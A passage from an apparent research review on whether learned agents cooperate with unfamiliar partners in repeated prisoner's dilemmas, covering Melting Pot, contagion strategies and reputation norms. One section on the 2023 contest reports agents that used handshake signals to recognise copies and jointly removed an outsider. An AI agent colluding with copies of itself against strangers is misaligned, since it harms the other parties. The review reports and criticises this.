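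These scores also omit what the bots earned. Across Melting Pot's mixed and cooperative games, the bots earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. Ranking the tested agents by how much they benefit unfamiliar partners could therefore give quite different results from ranking them by their own points.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite result for the prisoner's dilemma, with prosocial agents performing best. T had changed to 5, both players now left the game for the same length of time after a round, and the scenarios and training settings were also different, so we can't tell which change mattered. The result does show, at least, that cooperative agents don't always fail with strangers.

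The new version also added a two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which trained agents usually play more than 50 rounds with the same partner. Several of its held-out partners correspond closely to Axelrod's properties. The middle column summarises the advice in *Melting Pot 2.0*.

| Partner | What a good agent does | Property tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects forever | Never defects first | Niceness |
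| Cooperates for a while, then switches to defection | Stops cooperating | Retaliation |
| Plays Tit for Tat but sometimes defects anyway | Overlooks some defections | Generosity |
| Defects until punished, then plays Tit for Tat | Punishes, then cooperates once the partner does | Retaliation, then forgiveness |
| Usually cooperates whatever the agent does | Defects, if it can be sure of the partner | None; niceness costs points |

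To measure niceness, an experimenter has to choose how much red counts as a defection. Each player starts every round with one item of each colour, so even a player who collects only green items never cooperates completely. A player who adds three green items cooperates with probability 4/5, and two such players earn 2.76 points each instead of 3.

### The public contest

In 2023 a public contest invited teams to submit agents for four Melting Pot games, including the eight-player prisoner's dilemma. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 held-out scenarios. Eight of the teams beat the best earlier baseline.

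The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agents preferred red items, took green ones if they could see no red, and played the nearest available player once they had two items of either colour. These rules did not depend on how a partner had behaved. The team won on its results in other games, and was the weakest at the prisoner's dilemma among eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues analysed in detail.

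Another of the top six teams committed each of its agents to either cooperation or defection at the start. Its defecting agents could not begin an interaction, so they could not defect on each other. Two of the top six teams therefore did well overall without reciprocating in the game where Axelrod's criteria apply most directly.

Some teams also taught their agents to recognise teammates. In a game about claiming territory, the winner's agents fired a harmless beam when they first saw another player and treated any player that didn't do the same as an outsider. The organisers saw two agents from one entry remove the only outsider from the game, then share the land. Like the handshakes described earlier, such signals let copies cooperate with each other at a stranger's expense.

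The ranking encouraged this, because it counted only the submitted agents' points. Teams that scored highly often left the bots with low scores, especially if they had used hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues recommend using several measures of social welfare in future contests, and ranking entries game by game so that a team cannot win by excelling in only a few. (The successor contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), tested language-model agents.)

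The scenarios were also more familiar than "held-out" suggests. Teams had the code for 22 public scenarios, and the hidden ones were variations on the same themes. For ten days, teams could also see their scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios and revise their agents, so they could adapt to some of the test partners without seeing those partners' code.

### Signals as a test of clarity

Melting Pot's bots can test niceness, retaliation and forgiveness, but an agent gains little from being clear with them. They follow fixed rules and, unlike people and learning algorithms, do not learn how the agent will respond to them.

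*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms by having them play each other in a wide range of two-player repeated games. S++, which chooses from a set of ready-made strategies, did best overall. Some strategies steer the partner towards a particular way of cooperating and punish departures from it, while others adapt to the partner or guard against losses. S++ keeps a strategy as long as it earns enough and otherwise tries another, gradually lowering the payoff that counts as enough if results are poor.

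S++ succeeded with other algorithms but did not consistently establish cooperation with people. Pairs of people had the same difficulty. Crandall and colleagues then let players exchange nonbinding messages. A new version of the algorithm, S#, used messages to propose plans, threaten punishment and explain its reactions. It could do this because each of its strategies had a purpose that was easy to put into words.

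Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in pairs that included a person. People then cooperated with S# about as often as with each other. S# chose its moves in largely the same way with or without messages, so this is among the best evidence that clarity helps an agent cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It also supports the view that clarity depends on the observer, since people struggled to cooperate with S# without messages, while other algorithms needed only its moves.

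Still, the messages did more than make S# easier to predict. S# also took account of its partner's proposals when choosing a strategy, and its friendly or indignant messages may have influenced people in ways unrelated to predicting its next move. In a stricter test of clarity, the agent would send only accurate forecasts of how it would respond to cooperation and defection, and would ignore its partner's messages.

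### Profiling agents before they meet new partners

None of these studies directly measured Axelrod's four properties in a set of agents and then checked whether the measurements predicted those agents' cooperation with partners they had not met in training. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came close by estimating the Melting Pot contest entries' abilities, including reciprocity and forgiveness.

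Tešić and colleagues inferred each entry's abilities from its scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it required, and the researchers used seven of these labels. Their model gives each entry a base rate of success and seven abilities, one for each label, all between 0 and 1. It predicts a score by multiplying seven numbers, using the ability where the scenario requires it and the base rate where it doesn't. For example, an entry with a base rate of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.6 would have a predicted score of 0.95⁷ = 0.70 in a scenario that required none of these abilities, and 0.95⁶ × 0.6 = 0.44 in one that required only reciprocity.

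Some lower-scoring entries had significantly more reciprocity than some higher-scoring ones, while entries hardly differed in forgiveness. The highest-scoring entries had high base rates, which suggests that they did well mainly in scenarios that required none of these abilities.

This is useful evidence about the contest, but it can't show that reciprocity helps. "Reciprocity" here means scoring well in scenarios labelled as requiring it, so the measure already includes part of the result it is supposed to predict. An agent might score badly in such a scenario because it navigates poorly. Some labels, perhaps including forgiveness, applied to only a few scenarios, which may be why the entries looked so similar. The model's predictions were also not a test with new partners. Tešić and colleagues divided the data by blocks of five episodes, not by scenario, so the model had already been trained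 on other blocks from nearly every scenario it was tested on.

A direct comparison would measure each property separately by inserting defections into games, as described earlier. To see what this could add, suppose the held-out partner plays Tit for Tat for 100 rounds but defects by mistake in round 10.

| Agent | Mutual cooperation with its copy, no errors | Do two copies recover from a slip? | Rounds of mutual cooperation with the new partner |
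|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 100 | yes | 99 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 100 | yes | 95 on average |
| Tit for Tat | 100 | no | 9 |
| Grim Trigger | 100 | no | 9 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 100 | yes | 9 |

All five agents have the same self-play record, so it can't be used to predict how each will treat the new partner. Testing whether two copies recover from a slip is better, but it gives the wrong prediction for Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which recovers with its copy but never with Tit for Tat. Those two repeat a cycle in which only Tit for Tat defects, then only Win-Stay Lose-Shift defects, then both defect. This can be predicted from Win-Stay Lose-Shift's individual responses. Its p(CD) and p(DC) are both 0, so it retaliates and then keeps defecting after its partner has returned to cooperation.

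For learned agents, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Train many agents with several algorithms, and record how often each cooperates with its training partners.
2. Measure each agent's niceness, retaliation, generosity and forgiveness by inserting single and repeated defections. Measure clarity by how quickly a new learner comes to cooperate with it.
3. Pair the agents with partners that played no part in training or in step 2, including people and agents from other research groups. Record mutual cooperation and both players' scores.
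4. Predict the results of step 3 from the self-play record alone, then from the self-play record and the measured properties together. Compare the errors on agents and partners left out when fitting the predictions.

As in the library experiment proposed earlier, the last step should leave out whole families of partners at a time, and whole training algorithms. It should also compare the profile with a simpler predictor, the agent's average result with a handful of other new partners. If five trial games predict cooperation as well as a full profile, there is little practical reason to measure the four properties.

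Good predictions would still not show that the properties cause cooperation. Testing that requires changing one property at a time, as recommended earlier. For example, a small program could override a third of an agent's retaliations and make it cooperate instead. If the agent then cooperated more with error-prone strangers, generosity would be the reason. The same games would show how much more it lost to partners who defect on purpose.

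## Random encounters between agents that may not meet again

The tests described so far gave an agent many rounds with each new partner. In a random encounter, two agents are paired at random and may play a single round and never meet again. An agent can still be nice in that round, but it can retaliate or forgive only if it meets the same partner again and recognises it. Clarity also loses most of its use, because the partner sees the agent's only move too late to respond.

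An agent that can't recognise its partners can still react to a betrayal, but only by defecting on whoever comes next. A learned agent may do this by accident. If an agent playing Tit for Tat keeps its memory of the last move when it changes partners, it will defect on a stranger whenever its previous partner's last move was a defection. An experimenter should check what the agent remembers between partners before counting such a defection as retaliation.

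### How likely two agents are to meet again

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability d, and an agent meets a given partner in any round with probability p. Two agents who have just met will meet again in the next round with probability dp. They will miss each other once and meet in the round after that with probability d²(1 − p)p, and so on. The chance that they ever meet again is the sum

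dp + d²(1 − p)p + d³(1 − p)²p + ... = dp/(1 − d(1 − p)).

This is the effective continuation probability, which replaces Axelrod's w because the two agents earn nothing from each other between meetings. The table gives its value when d is 0.99 and every possible partner is equally likely.

| Possible partners | Effective continuation probability | Further meetings expected with the same partner |
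|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.9 |
| 49 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The 2/3 threshold for Tit for Tat means that an agent must expect at least two more meetings with the same partner. An agent can have up to 49 possible partners and still satisfy this threshold at d = 0.99, and up to 499 at d = 0.999. "Random pairing" can therefore describe both a group of four whose members meet often and a large population whose members rarely meet again.

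The calculation assumes that agents recognise each other, keep a separate memory of each partner and never make errors. Errors do more harm here than in an ordinary repeated game, because a pair has fewer chances to recover from them. Two Generous Tit for Tat players need three meetings, on average, to recover from an error, but with 49 possible partners they can expect only two.

### Cooperation without recognition

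Players who can't recognise anyone can still deter defection by punishing the whole population. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened in their own meetings. Players apply Grim Trigger to the population instead of to one partner. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who defects or is defected against then defects in every later round, whoever the partner is.

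A single defection then spreads through the population. The defector's first victim starts defecting on others, who do the same, so the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. In a population of 100, about half the players are defecting after six rounds and nearly everyone after ten. The original defector gains from betraying cooperators for a few rounds, but soon meets only defectors.

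The next table shows how large d must be, with Axelrod's payoffs, to make defecting first unprofitable. The first two methods require players to recognise each partner. The contagion figures for the two larger populations are approximate.

| Players | Tit for Tat with each partner | Grim Trigger with each partner | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
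| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.93 |

Contagion works with much less patient players because a defector can be punished without meeting the same victim again. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general conditions. Separate punishment by each partner works when (1 − d)N is small, where N is the number of players. Contagion deters a first defection when (1 − d) log N is small, and log N grows far more slowly than N.

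The threat works only if players are willing to carry it out. In a group of four with Axelrod's payoffs, a player who has just suffered a defection always does better by defecting in the next round. In a large group where only one other player has started defecting, the victim's next partner will almost certainly cooperate, so a patient victim may prefer to cooperate too and slow the spread of defection. To solve this, Kandori assumed that a player who cooperates with a defector loses a great deal, so nobody risks cooperating once defection has begun. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

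Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it falls in a certain range, they all return to cooperating. The chance of such an amnesty is just high enough that a player who has seen only cooperation is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once defection is spreading, one more defector does less additional damage, so victims now prefer to defect. With 100 players and d = 0.99, an amnesty occurs in about one round in ten.

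Ellison also showed that very patient players can do without the shared random number. They can split the rounds into, for example, ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on in one game and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on in another. A defection then affects play only in every tenth round, which makes the punishment milder, much as the shared random number does.

These strategies are nice, and they retaliate at once, but mostly against agents that did nothing wrong. An amnesty isn't forgiveness in Axelrod's sense either, since a random number triggers it whether or not the offender has reformed. The strategies also require everyone to follow the same rule. An agent from elsewhere that plays ordinary Tit for Tat would not know that an amnesty had taken place.

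### Errors and players who always defect

Errors are the obvious weakness of contagion. If each of 100 players has a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting by mistake, somebody does so in about one round in ten. Under Kandori's rule, the first such mistake ends cooperation for good. (Classic models of this kind mostly leave errors out, as Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*, note.)

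Ellison's amnesties let cooperation restart, so they can cope with errors that are rare across the whole population. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the 100 players would start a new wave of defection about ten rounds after each amnesty, and the next amnesty would come about ten rounds later. At 0.01 per cent, an error would come about 100 rounds after each amnesty, so the players would cooperate most of the time. With 1,000 players, the error rate would have to be 0.001 per cent to give the same result.

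Players who always defect are a worse problem than players who sometimes defect by mistake, because an amnesty doesn't change their behaviour. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, assumed that each player has a small, independent chance of being such a "bad type". They proved that if players can't recognise each other, cooperation disappears as the population grows, no matter how patient the other players are or what strategies they use.

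The proof relies on selfish players having an incentive to imitate bad types. In a large population, nobody knows exactly how many bad types there are, so one more defector looks much like ordinary variation. The other players can't respond strongly to it, because they would often be responding to chance. A selfish player can therefore defect in every round and lose very little future cooperation, and every other selfish player can reason the same way.

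One way to sustain cooperation is to keep groups small. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that, in a simple case, the best group size is on the order of one divided by the chance that a player is a bad type. If that chance is 1 per cent, a group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no bad types, and a group of 1,000 has almost no chance.

Players who recognise each other can refuse to cooperate with a bad type and still cooperate with everyone else, as in the first table. But Wolitzky reports a later proof that cooperation again collapses when (1 − d)N is large, so that any given pair rarely meets, unless the players have a richer source of information about one another, such as gossip.

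Contagion is therefore a poor basis for a learned agent's dealings with unfamiliar partners. It depends on a shared rule, very few errors and almost no unconditional defectors, and a population of agents from different developers may meet none of these conditions.

### People paired at random

Laboratory experiments show how much of this people manage in practice. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, divided 160 students into groups of four and paired them at random within the group in every round. After each round, the game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing. Each student played five games, each with a new group. The payoffs were T = 30, R = 25, P = 10 and S = 5.

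| What students could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only the moves in their own pair, without identities | 59.5% |
| See everyone's moves, without identities | 58.6% |
| See only their own pair, but pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner | 74.2% |
| See everyone's moves, with identities | 81.5% |

In theory, full cooperation was possible in all four conditions. Contagion needed a d of only 0.443, and punishing only the defector, which requires recognizing them, needed 0.5. Theory therefore doesn't explain why the students cooperated more in some conditions than in others.

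Nearly 60 per cent is a lot of cooperation among people who couldn't recognise each other, and the rate rose with experience, but the groups were very small, with only four people each. In extra sessions with groups of 14, cooperation averaged 23.6 per cent, though those students played only one game and had less chance to learn. Camera and Casari compare this with an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which groups of 6 to 14 cooperated only 6.3 per cent of the time, though the payoffs there rewarded cooperation less and the game was less likely to continue.

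When the students knew who their partners were, they mostly retaliated against people who had defected on them and took little notice of how a partner had treated others. That condition gave them both identities and full histories, so the 81.5 per cent can't be attributed to recognition alone. However, seeing everyone's moves without names made no difference.

The option to give up points to punish a partner allows retaliation within a single meeting. A selfish player should never use it, since it loses them points and nobody outside the pair finds out. Yet students who had cooperated with a defector used it 58 per cent of the time. Those who punished cooperated in the next round 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for those who didn't. Punishing the defector may have made them less inclined to take the betrayal out on the next stranger, although it's also possible that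 the more cooperative students were the ones who punished.

### Learning through Probing

In *Learning through probing*, Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018) ran two separate experiments. They tested the new learning method named in the title mainly in fixed pairs, and used a different learning method for agents paired at random.

Learning through Probing (LTP) tries to solve the problem that LOLA addressed, that an ordinary learner ignores how its moves change what its partner learns. Each LTP agent has two neural networks, a probe and a player. The probe finds out where a way of behaving leads, and the player learns from the results:

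1. The two agents' probes play each other and store the moves and payoffs.
2. The program sorts these rounds by outcome, into CC, CD, DC and DD.
3. Taking one group at a time, each probe learns from those rounds alone. The probes then play again and learn again, for five updates in all.
4. The program adds up the payoffs along the way as r₁ + ηr₂ + η²r₃ + η³r₄ + η⁴r₅. This total replaces the payoff from the original move.
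5. The player learns from the adjusted payoffs by Q-learning, and the probe then copies the player's policy.

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's later learning counts. At η = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a partner learns to defect as soon as the agent betrays it, and otherwise keeps cooperating. A betrayal is then worth 5 + η + η² + η³ + η⁴, and cooperation is worth 3 × (1 + η + η² + η³ + η⁴). Cooperation is worth more when η is above about 0.52. In the experiment, agents switched from defection to cooperation at an η of about 0.7. Partners in the experiment probably took more than one update to change their behaviour, which would raise the η needed for cooperation.

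The agents knew nothing about their partner except the last four rounds of moves, and their test games lasted 20 rounds. With η at 0.99, pairs of LTP agents consistently learned to cooperate. Pairs of ordinary Q-learners always ended up defecting. Pairs of Hyper-Q agents, which predict the partner's next move and choose the best response to it, also always ended up defecting, and did so fastest. An agent that predicts its partner will become less cooperative has more reason to defect.

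Unlike LOLA, LTP doesn't need access to the partner's parameters, but the partner also has to go through the probing phase. If the partner isn't a learner, the probe practises on it directly. Either way, the agent learns about its partner through repeated practice, which isn't possible with a stranger it will meet only once.

Anastassacos and Musolesi also trained all three kinds of learner against five fixed strategies from the Axelrod-Python library, in games of 100 rounds. Punisher and Forgetful Grudger cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for a limited time. Sneaky defects if the partner has just cooperated three times in a row, or has defected more often than it has cooperated. Prober opens with test moves, then either plays Tit for Tat or defects forever, depending on the response. The table gives each learner's average score.

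| Learner | Tit for Tat | Punisher | Forgetful Grudger | Sneaky | Prober |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 300 | 300 | 300 | 391.6 | 166.7 |
| Hyper-Q | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 305 |
| LTP | 300 | 300 | 300 | 384.9 | 154.5 |

Full mutual cooperation earns a score of 300, and all three learners got that score against the three strategies that punish defection. An agent can get 400 against Sneaky by alternating between cooperation and defection, which exploits Sneaky's tolerance of that pattern.

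Anastassacos and Musolesi conclude that LTP performs at least as well as Q-learning here, but it scored somewhat lower against Sneaky and Prober. LTP did worst against Prober, the partner most like a suspicious newcomer. The agents trained against all five partners, so none was held out.

### Q-learners in small societies

Anastassacos and Musolesi put two ordinary Q-learners into a small society and added fixed strategies one at a time. Each agent met partners at random, with every other member equally likely. A match lasted 20 rounds, and each agent updated after every match, 500 times in all. They don't say what the agents could observe in the societies. If it was the same as in the pairs, the learners saw the last four rounds but not who their partner was.

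On their own, the two Q-learners learned to defect. With one Tit for Tat player in the society, they did much better, and with two they consistently learned to cooperate, including with each other.

Comparing the two simplest policies suggests why one Tit for Tat player helped and two were enough. In a 20-round match with Tit for Tat, an agent earns 60 points by always cooperating and 24 by always defecting. The table shows an agent's average score per match under each policy, with the higher score in bold.

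| Tit for Tat players | Other learner always defects: cooperate / defect | Other learner always cooperates: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / **20** | 60 / **100** |
| One | **30** / 22 | 60 / **62** |
| Two | **40** / 22.7 | **60** / 49.3 |

With one Tit for Tat player, a learner still gains slightly by defecting if the other learner has become an unconditional cooperator. With two, cooperation pays whatever the other learner does. (The learners could also make their moves depend on their partner's, which this comparison ignores.)

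The other fixed strategies were less helpful. With Sneaky in the society, one learner became partly cooperative and scored very low, while the other mostly learned to defect. Sneaky is a poor partner for learning cooperation because, assuming it opens by cooperating, an agent that always cooperates gets only 9 points from it in 20 rounds, while one that always defects gets 24. Adding two Tit for Tat players reduced the defection, but one learner still took advantage of the other.

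Adding Punisher didn't produce cooperation, even though Punisher retaliates at once, like Tit for Tat. Anastassacos and Musolesi suggest that its punishments were less consistent, because their length depends on how often the partner has defected. If so, this is some evidence that clarity matters, though they didn't vary consistency separately from the severity of the punishment. Hyper-Q agents didn't learn to cooperate with each other in these societies.

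The experiment is an early demonstration that the mix of partners in training can make selfish learners cooperate, without any change to their rewards or learning rule. Weis and colleagues, discussed earlier, later got a similar effect from randomly generated strategies. But the experiment is weak evidence about how agents treat strangers, because "random encounter" here refers only to how partners were paired. Every match was long enough for Tit for Tat to retaliate 19 times, and each learner, in a society of four, met the same three partners repeatedly during training.

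### Whether habits from long games carry over

An agent that learned to cooperate first in long games also cooperates first with a stranger it meets only once, provided its training has ended and it can't tell how long the game will last. It is still uncertain whether the habit lasts when the agent keeps learning, or when it can tell the two kinds of game apart.

Suppose an agent keeps learning but can't tell whether it is in a single round with a cooperator or a 20-round match with Tit for Tat. Defecting on the first move gains it 2 points in a single round. In a match with Tit for Tat, the same move loses it 1 point, because the agent can cooperate from the second round on, and Tit for Tat will defect only once in return, for a total of 59 instead of 60. Opening with a defection therefore gives a higher average score per meeting once more than a third of the meetings are single rounds.

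If the long matches are with Grim Trigger instead, an agent that defects first loses 36 points, and opening with cooperation remains worthwhile until about 95 per cent of meetings are single rounds. Tit for Tat's forgiveness helps restore cooperation, but it also gives agents only a weak incentive to learn to cooperate first with strangers.

Research on people has to separate habit from other motives. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared single games with repeated games of known length to test two explanations for cooperation, altruism and the wish to build a reputation. In Camera and Casari's groups of 14, 55 per cent of first moves were cooperative, compared with an average of 23.6 per cent over the whole game. The students evidently arrived willing to cooperate and became less so as they played. Their initial willingness may have come from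 altruism, hope about the rest of the game, or the habit of dealing with people they would see again.

With learned agents, the experimenter chooses the rewards and knows the whole training history. An agent rewarded only with its own payoff was never trained to be altruistic. To test whether agents cooperate out of habit, researchers could train one group only on single rounds and another on a mixture of single rounds and long matches, telling every agent the length of the game before its first move. Both groups would then play single rounds with new partners. If the second group cooperated more, even though it had been told there would be no second round, the habit of cooperating would have carried over from the long matches.

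The researchers would also need to check that the second group had learned what the length signal means, for instance by testing whether it defects more in the last round of a long match. Otherwise, it might be cooperating only because it misunderstood the signal. The researchers could then let both groups keep learning in single rounds to see how long the habit of cooperating lasts. Defection scores higher in each of these rounds, so an agent that keeps exploring will probably stop cooperating eventually.

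## Reputation and choice of partner

An agent has a reason to cooperate with a stranger it will never meet again if other agents find out what it did, because later partners can then help agents that cooperated and refuse to help those that defected. This mechanism, called indirect reciprocity, requires some record of how a stranger has treated others, whereas the contagion strategies described earlier work without any information about partners.

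Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If two players each decide whether to donate to the other, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma. With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, as in many of the experiments above.

### Judging strangers by their last action

The simplest way to judge strangers is image scoring. A donor who cooperates gets a good reputation and a donor who defects gets a bad one, whoever the recipient was. A discriminator cooperates with good recipients and defects on bad ones.

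Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when Q-learners that refuse bad recipients will keep cooperating with good ones. The condition is

γq > c/b,

where γ is the weight of the next round's reward and q is the chance that a donor can see the recipient's reputation. The number of possible partners does not appear in it. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible partners, the effective continuation probability was only 0.09, far too low for separate reciprocity with each partner. With reputations, b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, donors only need to see the recipient's reputation in slightly more than half of their meetings.

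The agents in this model always defected on bad recipients and had to learn only how to treat good ones. That restriction hides a weakness of image scoring. Donating to a bad recipient lowers the donor's payoff and raises its reputation just as much as donating to a good one does. An agent with a reason to help good recipients therefore has an equal reason to help bad ones, and nobody gains by punishing defectors.

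Suppose Bob defects on a cooperator, and Alice then refuses to help Bob. Under image scoring, her refusal gives Alice a bad reputation too. Carol then refuses to help Alice and also gets a bad reputation, although only Bob did anything wrong. A rule based on standing avoids this by treating Alice's defection as justified. Under the simplest such rule, a player loses good standing only by defecting on somebody who has it, so Alice keeps hers and Carol helps her.

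The difference between image scoring and simple standing matters even if nobody defects on purpose. Suppose everyone is a discriminator and 1 per cent of intended donations fail. Under image scoring, a donor ends a round with a good reputation only if the recipient was good and the donation succeeded, so the share of good players shrinks by 1 per cent each round. After everyone has been a donor 100 times, only about 37 per cent are still good, and cooperation eventually disappears. Under simple standing, about 99 per cent of players are good at any time.

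### Eight stable rules

A more detailed rule can depend on the donor's action, the donor's current reputation and the recipient's reputation. These combine into eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling the donor good or bad. In an earlier search by Ohtsuki and Iwasa, only eight of these rules kept cooperation high and stable despite errors in acting and reporting. *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) analyses these eight rules, which agree about most situations.

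| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Donor's action | Donor's new reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Good | Cooperates | Good |
| Good or bad | Good | Defects | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Defects | Good |
| Good | Bad | Cooperates | Depends on the rule |
| Bad | Bad | Cooperates | Depends on the rule |
| Bad | Bad | Defects | Depends on the rule |

Each of the last three rows can be assigned good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Under Simple Standing, all three are good. Under Stern Judging, defecting on a bad recipient is always good and cooperating with one is always bad.

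Ohtsuki and Iwasa attribute the rules' success to their being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. These terms are close to Axelrod's but mean different things. "Nice" here means that followers of the rule keep cooperating with each other. They will still defect against a stranger who has a bad reputation but has never harmed them, so they would fail Axelrod's test of never defecting first.

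Retaliation now has three parts: identifying defectors, refusing to help them, and not blaming those who refuse. In an isolated pair, there is no one else to do the blaming. Forgiveness is closest to the p(DC) meaning, cooperating again with a partner who has reformed. A player with a bad reputation apologises by cooperating with a good recipient, and others then treat that player as good. The list omits clarity, but the model makes the stronger assumption that everyone uses the same rule and agrees about who is good.

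Geng and colleagues found that when reputations are public and accurate, all eight rules are stable for Q-learners if γ is above c/b. In their simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn the cooperative behaviour that goes with each rule, but the rule for judging others was fixed in advance.

### When observers disagree

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models players who each keep a private record of everyone's reputation. In its main simulations, players observed 90 per cent of the interactions between others and misperceived 5 per cent of the actions they saw.

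One mistake can then create further disagreements. Suppose Carol wrongly believes that Bob is bad and refuses to help him. Everyone else sees Carol defect on a good player and marks her as bad. Carol still considers herself good, so when they refuse to help her, she marks them as bad too. Players using Stern Judging ended up with opinions no better than chance, considering about half of all players good, including half of those who always defected.

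Hilbe and colleagues then let each rule compete with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, with players tending to copy whoever earned more. At b = 5 and c = 1, four of the rules, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging, were in use less than 1 per cent of the time. All four give a bad player a good reputation for defecting on another bad player, so defectors can regain a good reputation by defecting on each other. The most successful rule, Consistent Standing, was in use 89 per cent of the time, but even with this rule the population's cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent.

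*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a proof that Simple Standing, unlike Stern Judging, can be stable when judgements are private and can be mistaken. This is compatible with Simple Standing's poor result in the simulations, because a rule may resist a few defectors once everyone uses it and still be unable to spread among defectors. Axelrod makes the same distinction between stability and initial viability.

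Generosity, which repairs errors between two players, is much less useful here. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) tests two kinds of generosity. If observers sometimes overlook a bad action, they disagree even more about reputations because they overlook different actions. If donors sometimes help players they consider bad, defectors benefit. Generosity increased cooperation under only one of the eight rules, which did best when donors helped about 8 per cent of the recipients they considered bad.

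A more detailed record works better than two labels. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels with a score from −5 to 5. Each judgement moves the score by one point, and players compare it with a threshold when deciding whom to help, so a single misperception seldom changes anyone's decision. Three rules were then in use more than 80 per cent of the time, and cooperation stayed at around 85 per cent even when observers misperceived a tenth of actions. The four rules that let defectors restore their reputations by defecting on each other still failed.

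An agent that has met its partner before can also ignore what others report. Schmid's thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, finds that successful strategies use other people's experiences when the information is reliable and pairs meet only a few times, and rely on direct experience when reports are unreliable and pairs meet often.

### Letting agents choose their partners

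Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let selfish Q-learners choose whom to play. In each round, every agent saw only the others' last actions and picked one agent for a single game of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that was picked could not refuse to play. The payoffs were Axelrod's, except that T was 4. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for choosing moves.

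The society, which had 20 agents in the published examples, went through four phases:

1. **Defection.** The agents could not yet choose partners well, so cooperating brought no later benefit, and they learned to defect.
2. **Exploitation.** After about 2,500 training episodes, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, but mostly defected on them.
3. **Retaliation.** From about episode 5,000, agents learned to defect on exploiters, and exploitation fell steeply. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90 per cent of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last game.
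4. **Stable cooperation.** After about 15,000 episodes, most agents played Tit for Tat, and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

In the control experiment, which paired the agents at random, they quickly learned to defect and never learned a cooperative strategy.

The payoffs help explain why choice made such a difference. Defecting gains an agent 1 point whatever its partner does, while a game of mutual cooperation is worth 3. Defection therefore lowers an agent's total score if the resulting bad record loses it, on average, more than a third of one such game. The payoffs also protected early cooperators. An exploited cooperator got 0, the same as for not playing, so being chosen often by defectors did not directly lower its score, as it might have if S had been negative.

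"Tit for Tat" is unusual in this society because the agent copies its partner's last move even if the partner made that move against somebody else. This makes it a discriminator using image scoring, with the same weakness. An agent that punished a defector had a defection on its record, so others were less likely to choose it in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and earned the most, but they relied on the Tit for Tat players to keep defectors in check.

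When the agents explored more, they moved through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. With too little exploration, they did not reach the cooperative phase even in twice as many episodes. All the agents trained together, so the experiment shows how a society can learn to cooperate, but not how its members would treat a newcomer trained elsewhere.

### Learning how to judge

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced COOPER, an agent that learns how to judge others as well as how to act on its judgements. It keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. At each meeting, it does the following:

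1. It combines its own scores with those reported by its neighbours in a social network.
2. It decides how to act, using its partner's score and an estimate of its own reputation.
3. It updates the partner's score from the pair's last two meetings.

Rewards from the game train all three steps. In the tests with rule-based partners, training also penalised COOPER for disagreeing with its neighbours' scores.

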